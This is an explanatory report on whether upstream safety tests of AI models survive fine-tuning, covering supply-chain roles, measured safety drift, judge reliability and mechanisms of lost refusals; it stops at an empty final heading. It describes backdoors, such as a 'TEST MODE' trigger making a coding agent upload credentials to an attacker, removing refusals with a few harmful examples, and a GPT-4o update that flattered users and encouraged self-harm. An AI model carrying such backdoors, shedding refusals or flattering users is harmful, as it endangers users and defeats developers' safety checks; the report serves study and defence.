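# Fine-tuned AI models: whether upstream safety tests still hold, and who is liable for harm

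## Who handles an AI model between its first training and its users?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model, usually on a small set of data for one task or field. Companies do it because few can afford to build a model from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A bank or software company can instead adapt another company's model for a small fraction of that. The company that trained the original model will normally have tested it for safety, but the adapted model is a different model, and its users rarely deal with the company that ran the tests. It therefore matters whether the test results still hold after the adaptation and which company is liable if someone is harmed.

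Three main kinds of organisation handle an AI model before it reaches users. An upstream developer trains a model and supplies it to others. A downstream developer, or modifier, trains the supplied model further or builds it into a product. A deployer puts the finished system to use with real people. Chip makers, cloud companies and firms that sell or label data support them. One organisation often fills several of these roles, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) stresses, and can be upstream of one business and downstream of another. Cursor, which sells programming tools, built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

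A model can be modified more than once before it reaches users. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, 7% of downloads are of models that have been modified at least twice, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Many models can also be derived from the same one. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives (models made by modifying another model) of just four small models.

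### Training and testing upstream

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Text is converted to numbers, each layer combines them using its weights, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the weights to improve those probabilities.

In pre-training, the upstream developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a request for bomb-making instructions. The developer therefore trains it again, using two main methods.

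Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example requests paired with good answers. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each word of a good answer more probable, given the words before it. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log *p*(word | preceding words) over all the example answers. This sum is zero only if the model would produce every example answer with certainty.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can be crude. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), models learning to repair software scored 1 for fixing the fault, a fraction for a failed repair that resembled the correct one, and 0 for producing no repair.

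Safety training uses the same two methods. Developers include refusals of harmful requests in the SFT examples and give harmful answers lower scores during RL. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so an engineer can't lock it in place separately, and anyone who later adjusts those weights may change it.

An upstream safety test is essentially a list of prompts and a way of marking the replies. The set that Han and Takahashi assembled, for example, contains 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total. Some prompts ask for plainly harmful help and some for help with cyberattacks. Others are innocent questions that sound dangerous, which catch a model that refuses too much, and the rest check general knowledge and reasoning. The most important safety figure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful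 test requests that a model carries out.

A model can do well on safety tests that use direct requests and badly on those that use role-play, and a buyer who sees only the average score will not know. The reporting form in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) has separate entries for direct requests, paraphrased requests, requests wrapped in role-play, pressure that builds over several turns, and deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. It also has fields for the number of prompts, the date, whether people or another AI model graded the answers, and whether anyone repeated the test after later changes to the model.

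Some developers also test modified versions of the models they release. OpenAI fine-tuned copies of its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and reported that the copies did not reach its threshold for high capability. This is useful evidence about how dangerous the models could become if malicious users fine-tuned them, but it does not show whether the models' refusals would survive an ordinary customer's fine-tuning.

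### Release: hosted service or open weights

The upstream developer next decides how much access to give outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a range from models no outsider can use, to models customers can use only over the internet, to models whose weights, data and code anyone can download. A downstream developer needs one of two arrangements to fine-tune a model.

With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, the supplier trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result without holding the weights. Microsoft, for example, does not let customers download a model they have tuned on its hosted service. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) calls this arrangement co-creation because the upstream company provides the model and computing power, and the downstream firm provides data and knowledge of its field.

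A host that keeps a model's weights can continue to run safety checks when customers fine-tune it. Microsoft scans the training data, stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and then tests the tuned model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes tests in 13 categories, including self-harm, illicit acts and advice that violates company policy. OpenAI blocks any tuned model that fails too many examples in one category. It still tells customers to run their own evaluations, and they need to, because a host's general check cannot cover what a particular clinic or bank needs. OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new users in May 2026, existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, and models already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires their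 base models.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download, run, further train and share them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish content filters alongside the weights, but users can switch them off.

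After releasing an open-weight model, the developer can neither observe how others use it nor make them install a corrected version, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The document comes from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI.

### Fine-tuning, integration and deployment

The downstream developer now trains the model on its own examples, and may not need many. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 and suggests starting with 50. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of hardware for a large model. Many firms therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the weights instead.

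Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers called weights. One such table, *W*, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and trains two thin tables, *B* (4,096 rows by 8 columns) and *A* (8 rows by 4,096 columns). Their product, *BA*, is the same size as *W*, and the model then computes with *W* + *BA*. Together, *B* and *A* hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*.

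LoRA does not alter the upstream weights, but this should not reassure a buyer, because the model that answers users runs on the sum of those weights and the add-on. The add-on is also a small file that people can trade separately. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) counts such add-ons as additional models, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that people now routinely share them openly. A product may therefore combine an upstream model from one stranger with an add-on from another.

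The model still has to be built into a product, a stage called integration. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and web access. The downstream developer writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to records or search tools and adds its own filters. The deployer then chooses settings and decides who may use the system, for what purposes, and how closely to supervise it.

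Each of these steps can change how the system behaves. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use the image of a blended soup, in which it is hard to tell which ingredient tastes off. They argue that auditors mostly test either the model by itself or the finished application as a black box, and so learn little about how the parts interact.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can test |
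|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Its training data, weights and test results; very little after an open release | Everything before release; afterwards, only a model it hosts | The model as supplied, plus modifications it thinks to try |
| Downstream developer | Its own data and product; the weights, if open; seldom the upstream training data | The weights (through the host, if hosted), instructions and filters | The derivative and the product built around it |
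| Deployer | Its users, their circumstances and the system's answers | Settings, supervision, and whether to use the system at all | The finished system, from outside |
| Person affected | The answer or decision | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that nobody in such a chain has the complete picture. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not its eventual uses. The firm that adapts it is often smaller and less technically able. The organisation that uses it understands the setting best, yet may never hear of failures that others found further up. Commercial secrecy explains some of this, but some risks are unknown to everyone, because they arise only when one company's component meets another's. (Reed and colleagues call the adapting firm the "deployer"; the EU's AI Act gives that name to the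 organisation that uses the system.)

### How a good test result can mislead a buyer

A software firm might read an upstream safety report, see that the model complied with few harmful requests in testing, and build on that model. This can go wrong in two ways.

The model may have lost a safety property during fine-tuning. Safety drift is a change in a model's measured safety caused by later modification. It can be an improvement or a loss, though buyers worry about losses. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported losses in both a hosted and an open model, some of them caused by harmless training data.

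The model may also have kept a bad property that the test missed. The clearest case is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the training data or the weights, which is called poisoning. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the trigger was a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE", and the behaviour was to upload a file of credentials to an attacker's server. On code without the comment, the model worked as usual.

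Li and colleagues also separate the two problems by whether the bad behaviour depends on a trigger, and add that a single attack can cause both. A buyer who reruns the upstream test on the derivative will detect a lost safeguard, provided the test originally measured that safeguard, but will probably miss a backdoor because the test prompts still don't contain the trigger.

### An invented example, and four legal terms

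In this invented case, a developer releases an open-weight model with a safety report. In the report's tests, the model nearly always told people with risky medical questions to check with a doctor or pharmacist. A software firm downloads the model, fine-tunes it on several thousand past exchanges between nurses and patients, and sells it as an assistant that answers patients' messages. The firm checks the assistant's accuracy and tone but does not repeat the developer's safety tests. A clinic buys the assistant and switches it on. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can use a certain brand of ibuprofen for her back. The assistant tells her to go ahead. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, and a week later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

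The story has two versions, and the patient and the clinic see the same bad answer in both. In the lost-safeguard version, training on brisk, helpful replies made the model less likely to urge caution, and rerunning the developer's tests on the firm's model would have revealed the change. In the backdoor version, someone had poisoned the upstream training data so that the model recommends that brand whenever a message names it. The developer's tests missed this, and the firm's training didn't remove it.

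Whether she can recover anything, and from whom, depends on four legal ideas. A regulatory duty is an obligation the law imposes in advance, such as testing or keeping records, and an authority can enforce it even when nobody has been harmed. A contractual indemnity is one company's promise to cover another's specified losses, such as the clinic's costs if a patient sues, and it does not change the patient's own rights. Strict liability is liability for harm from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger.

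Negligence claims are weakened most when knowledge is divided among the parties. The developer never heard of the clinic, and the clinic never saw the developer's tests, so each can argue that it could not have foreseen the harm to the patient.

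## Does a model that passed its safety tests still pass after fine-tuning?

In the version of the clinic's story where the safeguard was lost, a firm trained a cautious model on ordinary messages between nurses and patients, and the model became less cautious. Researchers have checked many times whether this happens by testing a model, fine-tuning it and running the same test again. The result depends a good deal on the model, the training data and the test.

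### The 2023 experiments

Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues published the best-known early result in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's hosted service, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The group first trained on openly harmful examples. Between 10 and 100 were enough, and the job cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service, according to the group's later policy brief for Stanford HAI. The tuned model would then help with bomb-making and malware, although no training example covered either. The group concluded that the tuning had removed a general tendency to refuse rather than taught the model new misbehaviour. They then wrote examples with no harmful content, meant only to make the model more obliging. Content filters did not flag these, and again 10 to 100 were enough.

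The group also tuned both models without trying to weaken their safeguards, using Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), which reviews this work, reports that both models gave more harmful answers on average after the tuning, though their safeguards did not disappear entirely. Another group later found the same kind of safety loss in Llama-2-7b-Chat after tuning it on primary-school maths problems.

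Fine-tuning removes a model's refusals much more thoroughly when that is its purpose. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment on Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights, which refused every unsafe instruction before they were fine-tuned on harmful examples and about 1% afterwards. A clinic's supplier is not trying to remove refusals, so the Alpaca and Dolly runs are the better guide to its situation.

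### Newer models and ordinary data

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, 2026) ran a similar experiment on four open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, all newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, with 3 to 8 billion weights each. They fine-tuned each model with one pass through a harmless data set, using the same LoRA recipe each time. Before and after fine-tuning, they measured how often the model refused harmful requests on seven benchmarks and averaged the rates. The table gives the change in that average in percentage points; a dash marks a combination they did not run.

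| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the sixteen fine-tuned models refused fewer harmful requests than before, and one stayed the same. The median fall was about 25 percentage points. Refusal rates fell little in any model fine-tuned on maths, and a lot in every model fine-tuned on general instructions. The effect of fine-tuning on code varied by model. Llama 3.2 3B went from refusing 78% of harmful requests to refusing under 14%, while Qwen3 4B hardly changed. A firm therefore can't reliably predict how much a model's refusal rate will fall just from knowing that it was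 fine-tuned on code.

*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* tests a case closer to a commercial product. Open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 5,000 real pairs of messages from booking support, then tested on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests spread evenly over 44 categories. Before tuning, the models strongly refused 42.6% of the requests on average. After tuning, they strongly refused less than 10%, and safety declined most when the training messages still contained personal information.

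In all of these experiments, the researchers made the derivatives themselves. Results are more mixed for derivatives that other people built and published. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models as controllers for robots that attend to patients, and compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models had a lower rate of safety violations than their counterparts and seven did not. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.451).

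Although the average change was not significant, the results differed consistently between families of models. The UltraMedical models did better than the Llama models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse than their counterparts. Results for Google's MedGemma were mixed, with more violations in the 4-billion-weight version and fewer in the 27-billion-weight one. A hospital that read only the average could unknowingly pick a model that did worse than its counterpart.

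In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models, including widely used medical and legal derivatives and some that they tuned themselves from open models. They used both general safety benchmarks and ones specific to medicine and law. The changes after fine-tuning were large and often contradictory, with the same model improving on some benchmarks and getting worse on others. They conclude that developers and regulators can't rely on tests of the upstream model alone.

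Published derivatives fare better, on the whole, than the ones Seth and colleagues made. One possible reason is that a company releasing a medical model may add safety examples to its training data, while a plain recipe leaves them out. The published pairs also differ in training method and in many other ways. Selection matters too, because Han and Takahashi picked their 14 models by reading the descriptions on Hugging Face, and included some whose makers had removed the refusals on purpose. They warn that their set leans towards well-documented models. A set chosen this way can show that losses occur and how bad they get, but the share of all public derivatives that have lost a safeguard remains unknown.

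### Losses in one language and not another

An upstream safety report may cover only English, or mostly English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on harmless data translated into nine languages. Results varied with the language of both the training data and the test. In some settings, compliance with adversarial prompts rose fourfold. Scores for general ability did not track these changes, so a firm that tested only general ability would have had no warning.

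Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) studied one such case in *Lost in Refusal*. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, Cohere's multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples, split equally among English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave it 291 harmful requests in each language and used an automatic classifier to flag unsafe answers. The flagged share of Korean answers rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, averaged over three training runs. The Chinese share rose by 4.4 percentage points. The English share rose by 0.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

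To test whether poor Korean training data was the cause, the researchers removed all of it and trained the model on English and Chinese alone. The Korean rate was still about 18%. The Thai rate rose by 11.7 points, although the training data had never included Thai. A firm that fine-tuned this model in English and checked only the flagged English answers would have released it believing it was safe.

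### How much of the change is measurement?

Most of these figures come from using one AI model to mark another's answers, since few teams can read thousands of answers themselves. The marking model is often called a judge, or a guard if its developer built it as a safety filter. If fine-tuning changes the style of a model's answers, that alone may change the guard's marks.

A fine-tuned model can score worse on a safety test because useless answers are counted as harmful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four models on five harmless data sets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks. One data set, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions, each answered with a single letter. After training on it, a Qwen3 4B model also answered many safety prompts with a single letter.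 Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, flagged many of those answers as unsafe, although a single letter gives no help to someone asking how to commit a crime. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% for Qwen3 4B and from 7% to 36% for Qwen3 8B.

The model in that example had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and the guard classified its incoherent answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of the answers alongside their safety. Their measure is perplexity, which here means how improbable the text is according to a separate language model. They also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the product's own task, because a yes/no classifier will never get an open-ended request from a user but might get a harmful multiple-choice question.

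The changes in their other results were mostly much smaller. For each of the four models and four of the data sets, they picked the version that was most accurate at its new task, as a developer would. After tuning, the harmful-answer rate was higher in 11 of these 16 cases and lower in 5. Most of the changes were under 3 points. The only big improvements were in Qwen3 4B, whose rate fell from 27% to between 5% and 14% on three of the data sets. So harmless fine-tuning can also improve a poor safety score.

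#### Different tests, different verdicts

Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe can depend on the benchmark. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on primary-school maths. The tuned model gave harmful answers much less often than the original on SORRY-Bench, but more often on a set of plainly malicious prompts from another benchmark, BeaverTails. Seth and colleagues report an even wider split between two sets of harmful requests. Their medical version of the same Llama model refused 79.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 22.1% of those in AdvBench.

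The choice of judge also matters, and may explain why two studies from the same research group at the National Research Council of Canada seem to disagree. Developers usually train a model for several epochs, or passes through the training data. Fraser and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose or stayed level with more epochs. In a later study, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse over the first two epochs and then recovered. Fraser and colleagues used a judge that assesses whether the model fulfilled the request, while the later study relied mainly on Llama Guard, which assesses whether the answer is harmful.

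When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both judges to a small Llama model tuned on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first epoch and the fifth, while compliance rose overall. A model can comply with more requests and still give less harmful answers, particularly if it is small and its answers are poor. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner. One tuned Llama model replied with a weak remark about the economy, which the judge recorded as compliance.

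Seth and colleagues trained for one epoch, which is about when safety is at its worst, according to Vishnubhotla and colleagues. If so, the figures in Seth and colleagues' table may overstate the loss of safety in a product trained for five epochs. On Fraser and colleagues' account, the figures don't overstate it. Nobody has settled this, so the only sensible course for a developer is to test the version it intends to ship.

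#### Checking the guard against people

*Lost in Refusal* is unusual in having people read the answers. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from the original and the tuned model without knowing which was which. All three found more unsafe answers from the tuned model, with increases of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points. The guard was right that unsafe answers had increased, but its figure for the same training run, 14.1 points, was at least a third higher than any reader's.

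One author also read two sets of Korean answers from this model. In the first set, with 94 prompts, the author marked one of the original model's answers unsafe and five of the tuned model's. In the second, with 145 prompts, the author marked five of the original's unsafe and eleven of the tuned model's. Like the outside readers, the author found more unsafe answers after tuning, but the counts are too small to rule out chance.

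Nikkumbh and colleagues also ran the guard on answers to harmless Korean prompts. If a guard responds only to harm, fine-tuning should hardly change how often it flags these answers, but the rate rose by 5.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 12.7-point rise on harmful prompts leaves 7.2 points, close to what the readers found. The subtraction is rough because the harmless prompts were written to look dangerous and nobody read the answers to them.

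They also tested whether any change to the weights would have done the same damage, by applying two sets of random changes to the original model, each matched in size to the fine-tuning change in every part of the model. The share of Korean answers that the guard flagged moved by +0.3 and −0.3 points, compared with +14.1 for the real fine-tuning. So the guard does not flag more answers just because a model has been altered, and the damage depends on the direction of the weight changes as well as their size.

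The tuned model had also become slightly worse at following instructions in general, which might have explained the lost safety. To test that, they trained the model to summarise news articles. It became much better at summarising, and the Korean rate still rose, though only by 4.5 points. Its general score fell again, so the test only partly separates the two effects.

A repeat on a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, produced a less certain result. The guard's figure for Korean rose from 19% to 40%. Two people who read the answers found no increase, but two later readers did. Nikkumbh and colleagues call the increase likely but not established, which seems right, since a guard's figure can look decisive even when human readers disagree.

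### How far apart must two scores be?

Suppose a buyer reads that the upstream model complied with 20% of harmful requests, then measures 24.5% on the fine-tuned version. The increase could be a real loss of safety, or it could be due to chance, which has two separate sources here.

The first is the choice of prompts. A score on 440 prompts resembles a poll of 440 people: another 440 would give a slightly different figure. If a model's true compliance rate is *p* and the test has *n* prompts, the standard error of the score, its typical distance from the truth, is

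√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 440, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/440), or about 0.021. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 0.029, because both scores are uncertain. By the usual convention, a difference is hard to attribute to sampling when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, a threshold of about 0.057 here. Two scores near 75% therefore need to be about 6 points apart. Scores near 10% vary less, so they need to be only about 4 points apart. For the buyer's 20% and 24.5%, the threshold is about 5.5 points, and the 4.5-point gap is below it.

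The buyer can learn more from the individual answers than from the percentages. Suppose both models faced the same 440 prompts and the verdict changed on 60 of them, with 40 going from refusal to compliance and 20 the other way. The net change is 20 prompts, the same 4.5 points. If the tuning had made no difference overall, each changed verdict would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only slightly more than 1% of the time. The same safety test therefore gives fairly strong evidence of a loss. This method is called McNemar's test, and Nikkumbh and colleagues used it on their own results. Customers can't use it if the upstream developer publishes only percentages.

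The second source of luck is the training. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. To measure the seed's effect, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Alpaca and on Dolly, using five seeds for each combination and saving a copy after each of five epochs, for 100 copies in all. A side experiment in which a model trained on its own answers brought the total to 150. The largest gap between seeds was for a Llama model after four epochs on Dolly, where the harmful compliance rate was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, despite identical data and settings.

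Nine points is more than the margin for sampling, though these were the best and worst of five runs in the most extreme case, so it exaggerates the usual spread. It suggests a standard deviation between seeds of about 4 points. Taking a more modest 3 points, the margin for comparing two training recipes with one run each becomes

1.96 × √(2 × (0.021² + 0.03²)) ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 points where it was 6. More prompts help very little. Ten times as many, 4,400, would cut the sampling margin to under 2 points but leave the combined margin at 8 or 9. Only more training runs reduce the part that comes from the seed.

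A clinic that buys one finished model can ignore the seed, because the random choices are already fixed in its weights. The seed matters again when the supplier retrains on this year's messages with last year's settings and assumes last year's test result still holds. It also matters to anyone who reads a single-run study and expects the same result from their own product.

Fine-tuned models are also less consistent when the same model is tested repeatedly. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt because it usually chooses each word partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. When Fraser and colleagues ran the benchmark five times on each model, without changing the model between runs, scores generally varied more for the tuned models than for the originals. One tuned model rebuked a user for requesting a racist message one time and wrote it another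 time.

The losses are still real. Fraser and colleagues, using other people's answers, found that tuning raised harmful compliance substantially above the original level in every combination of model and data they tried, whichever seed they used. The three Korean rates behind the 17.9% average were 15.5%, 18.9% and 19.2%, all far above 5.2%. The table from Seth and colleagues needs more care because each entry comes from one run. Five of its sixteen changes are smaller than 6 points and could easily be noise. The other eleven are larger than 15 points, and the seed effects that Fraser and colleagues measured are too small to explain them.

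Nearly all of the controlled experiments used open models with 8 billion weights or fewer, because those are cheap to train repeatedly. When Fraser and colleagues tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the hosted service, the results followed a very different trend from those of the open models. They suspected that OpenAI was applying extra safety measures they couldn't see. It is an open question how well the experiments' figures apply to the largest current models.

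### What the upstream score is worth to a buyer

A good upstream score describes one set of weights, answering particular prompts and scored by a particular judge. It is direct evidence for a firm that uses the model unchanged, but it may not even help a firm that fine-tunes to choose a starting model. In the figures from Seth and colleagues, Qwen3 4B had the lowest refusal rate of the four models before tuning, at 65.5%. After tuning on code it had the highest, at 65.2%, because the others had fallen so far. Llama 3.2 3B went from second place to last. Someone choosing the base for a coding assistant by its published refusal rate would have preferred either Llama model to Qwen, but both refused less often than Qwen after tuning on code. After tuning on maths, the original ranking held.

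Rerunning the upstream test on the derivative is necessary, but it can miss the failure that matters most to the buyer. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assist with credit risk. Its refusal rate on general safety benchmarks fell by only 4 points, which most firms would accept. But when they gave it prompts designed to elicit unlawful lending discrimination, it refused none of them, and 96% of its answers cited protected characteristics such as sex or religion as reasons for a decision. The general benchmarks were unlikely to catch this because they cover topics such as bomb-making and malware, which have little to do with loan applications.

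The firm in the clinic's story could have had the same problem. If the upstream report had covered only weapons, hate speech and crime, the firm could have repeated every test, got the same scores, and still sold an assistant that tells a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen.

A firm that fine-tunes a model can use the upstream report as a baseline if the developer publishes enough to repeat the test: the prompts, the judge, the temperature and preferably the model's answers. The firm can then compare the original and fine-tuned models prompt by prompt and add questions from its own field. Nikkumbh and colleagues advise testing in every language the product will serve, running harmless prompts through the same guard, and having a native speaker read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

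For a small model, the computing costs very little. Nikkumbh and colleagues did the fine-tuning for their main experiment on one Apple laptop, and the rented machines for the rest cost $39.60 at list price. Reading the model's answers takes longer, and a firm has to find people who can do it. For a medical AI assistant, that means someone who can recognize a dangerous answer.

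## Why can harmless training data weaken a model's safeguards?

Models fine-tuned on everyday instructions or booking messages start to help with harmful requests that don't appear in their training data. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. Firms have a practical interest in which one is right, because a good explanation would let them identify risky data before training on it, rather than only account for the damage after a test has found it.

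### Forgetting

A neural network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one, because both tasks use the same weights and the new training data do not penalise errors on the old task. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it since the 1980s. A model could lose its ability to refuse harmful requests in the same way.

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from new content or from retraining itself. They had a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, answer the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on its own answers, using five random seeds. It complied with far fewer harmful requests than copies trained on human-written answers. With the Dolly questions, it was safer than the original model after one epoch and only slightly less safe by the end of training.

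The way supervised fine-tuning works helps explain this. Training raises the probability of each example answer. When people write the answers, the first training step moves the model in a consistent direction. If the answers are instead random samples from the model itself, their effects cancel out on average, because the model already produces each answer about as often as it appears in the data.

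Training a model on its own answers does not always protect it, though. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the same small Llama on its own answers to general-knowledge questions, and its accuracy on other tasks fell by an average of 34.6 percentage points. It fell by 28.9 points after training on a much larger model's answers, and by only 0.3 after reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training. Two of the other tasks were safety tests, but the average doesn't show how much accuracy fell on them.

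Chen and colleagues kept only the correct answers, so their examples no longer matched what the model would normally produce. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also five times that of Fraser and colleagues. Either difference could explain why the results disagree.

### The first few words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7b-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Before safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1%, because text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore produce good test scores while changing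 little beyond an answer's opening words.

Ordinary fine-tuning data can accidentally disrupt that opening. Chat models learn to start helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Training examples that go straight to a summary or a database query don't start this way, so training changes the first few words most, which is also where refusals start. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on summaries of conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten steps and to 25.5% after more than 600.

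They then altered the training so that the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of the model's answers could hardly change. After training on summaries, the harmful-answer rate was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% after ordinary training, and the summaries were almost as good. But a mild constraint applied equally to every token did nearly as well, at 3.9%, which weakens the support for the theory. Extra protection for the first five tokens added little when the training data were harmless, though it was crucial when they were openly harmful, where the rate was 4.6% with it and 86.2% without it.

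The constrained runs also began with smaller steps than the ordinary ones, which may have prevented some of the early damage. Training on the same summaries barely reduced the safety of Google's Gemma 7B (1.8% to 2.0%), so a mismatch in opening words does not always cause harm.

### Refusal signals inside the model

As a model reads a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat patterns in these numbers as directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to *WRDO* (2026), refusal in many open models depends, to a first approximation, on a single direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) defines this direction as one that makes a model refuse even harmless requests when strengthened and answer harmful ones when removed.

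Refusal could be easy to disturb because it depends on so little. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction shifts during ordinary fine-tuning in three models, with the largest shifts early in training. The paper only conjectures that this shift contributes to the loss of safety.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, examined whether the refusal signal remains after fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned every weight of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, and its harmful compliance rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They then compared the refusal and compliance signals layer by layer in a version of the model with extra safety training. The refusal signal grew as it did before fine-tuning, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful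 requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the last stage, which turns this detection into a refusal.

In one test, copying the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of refusal's lead over compliance. This result is less conclusive than it sounds, because a model computes its next word directly from the final layer, and copying those activations would restore almost any lost behaviour.

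The ease of restoring refusals is better evidence that the model could still refuse. Training on ten safety examples cut the harmful compliance rate to zero, and ten examples seem too few to teach refusal from scratch. In the version with the most safety training, starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. So "forgetting" is a misleading word for what those 100 examples did to refusals.

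The training in this experiment was harsh enough that the model's score on a general-knowledge test also fell, from 69% to 55%, and to 28% with 5,000 examples, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA with the same 100 examples, harmful compliance was 2.4%, lower than before training. But it reached 44.8% when they used LoRA with 5,000 examples, which is a more realistic amount of training data for a commercial product.

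### What one training step does to safety

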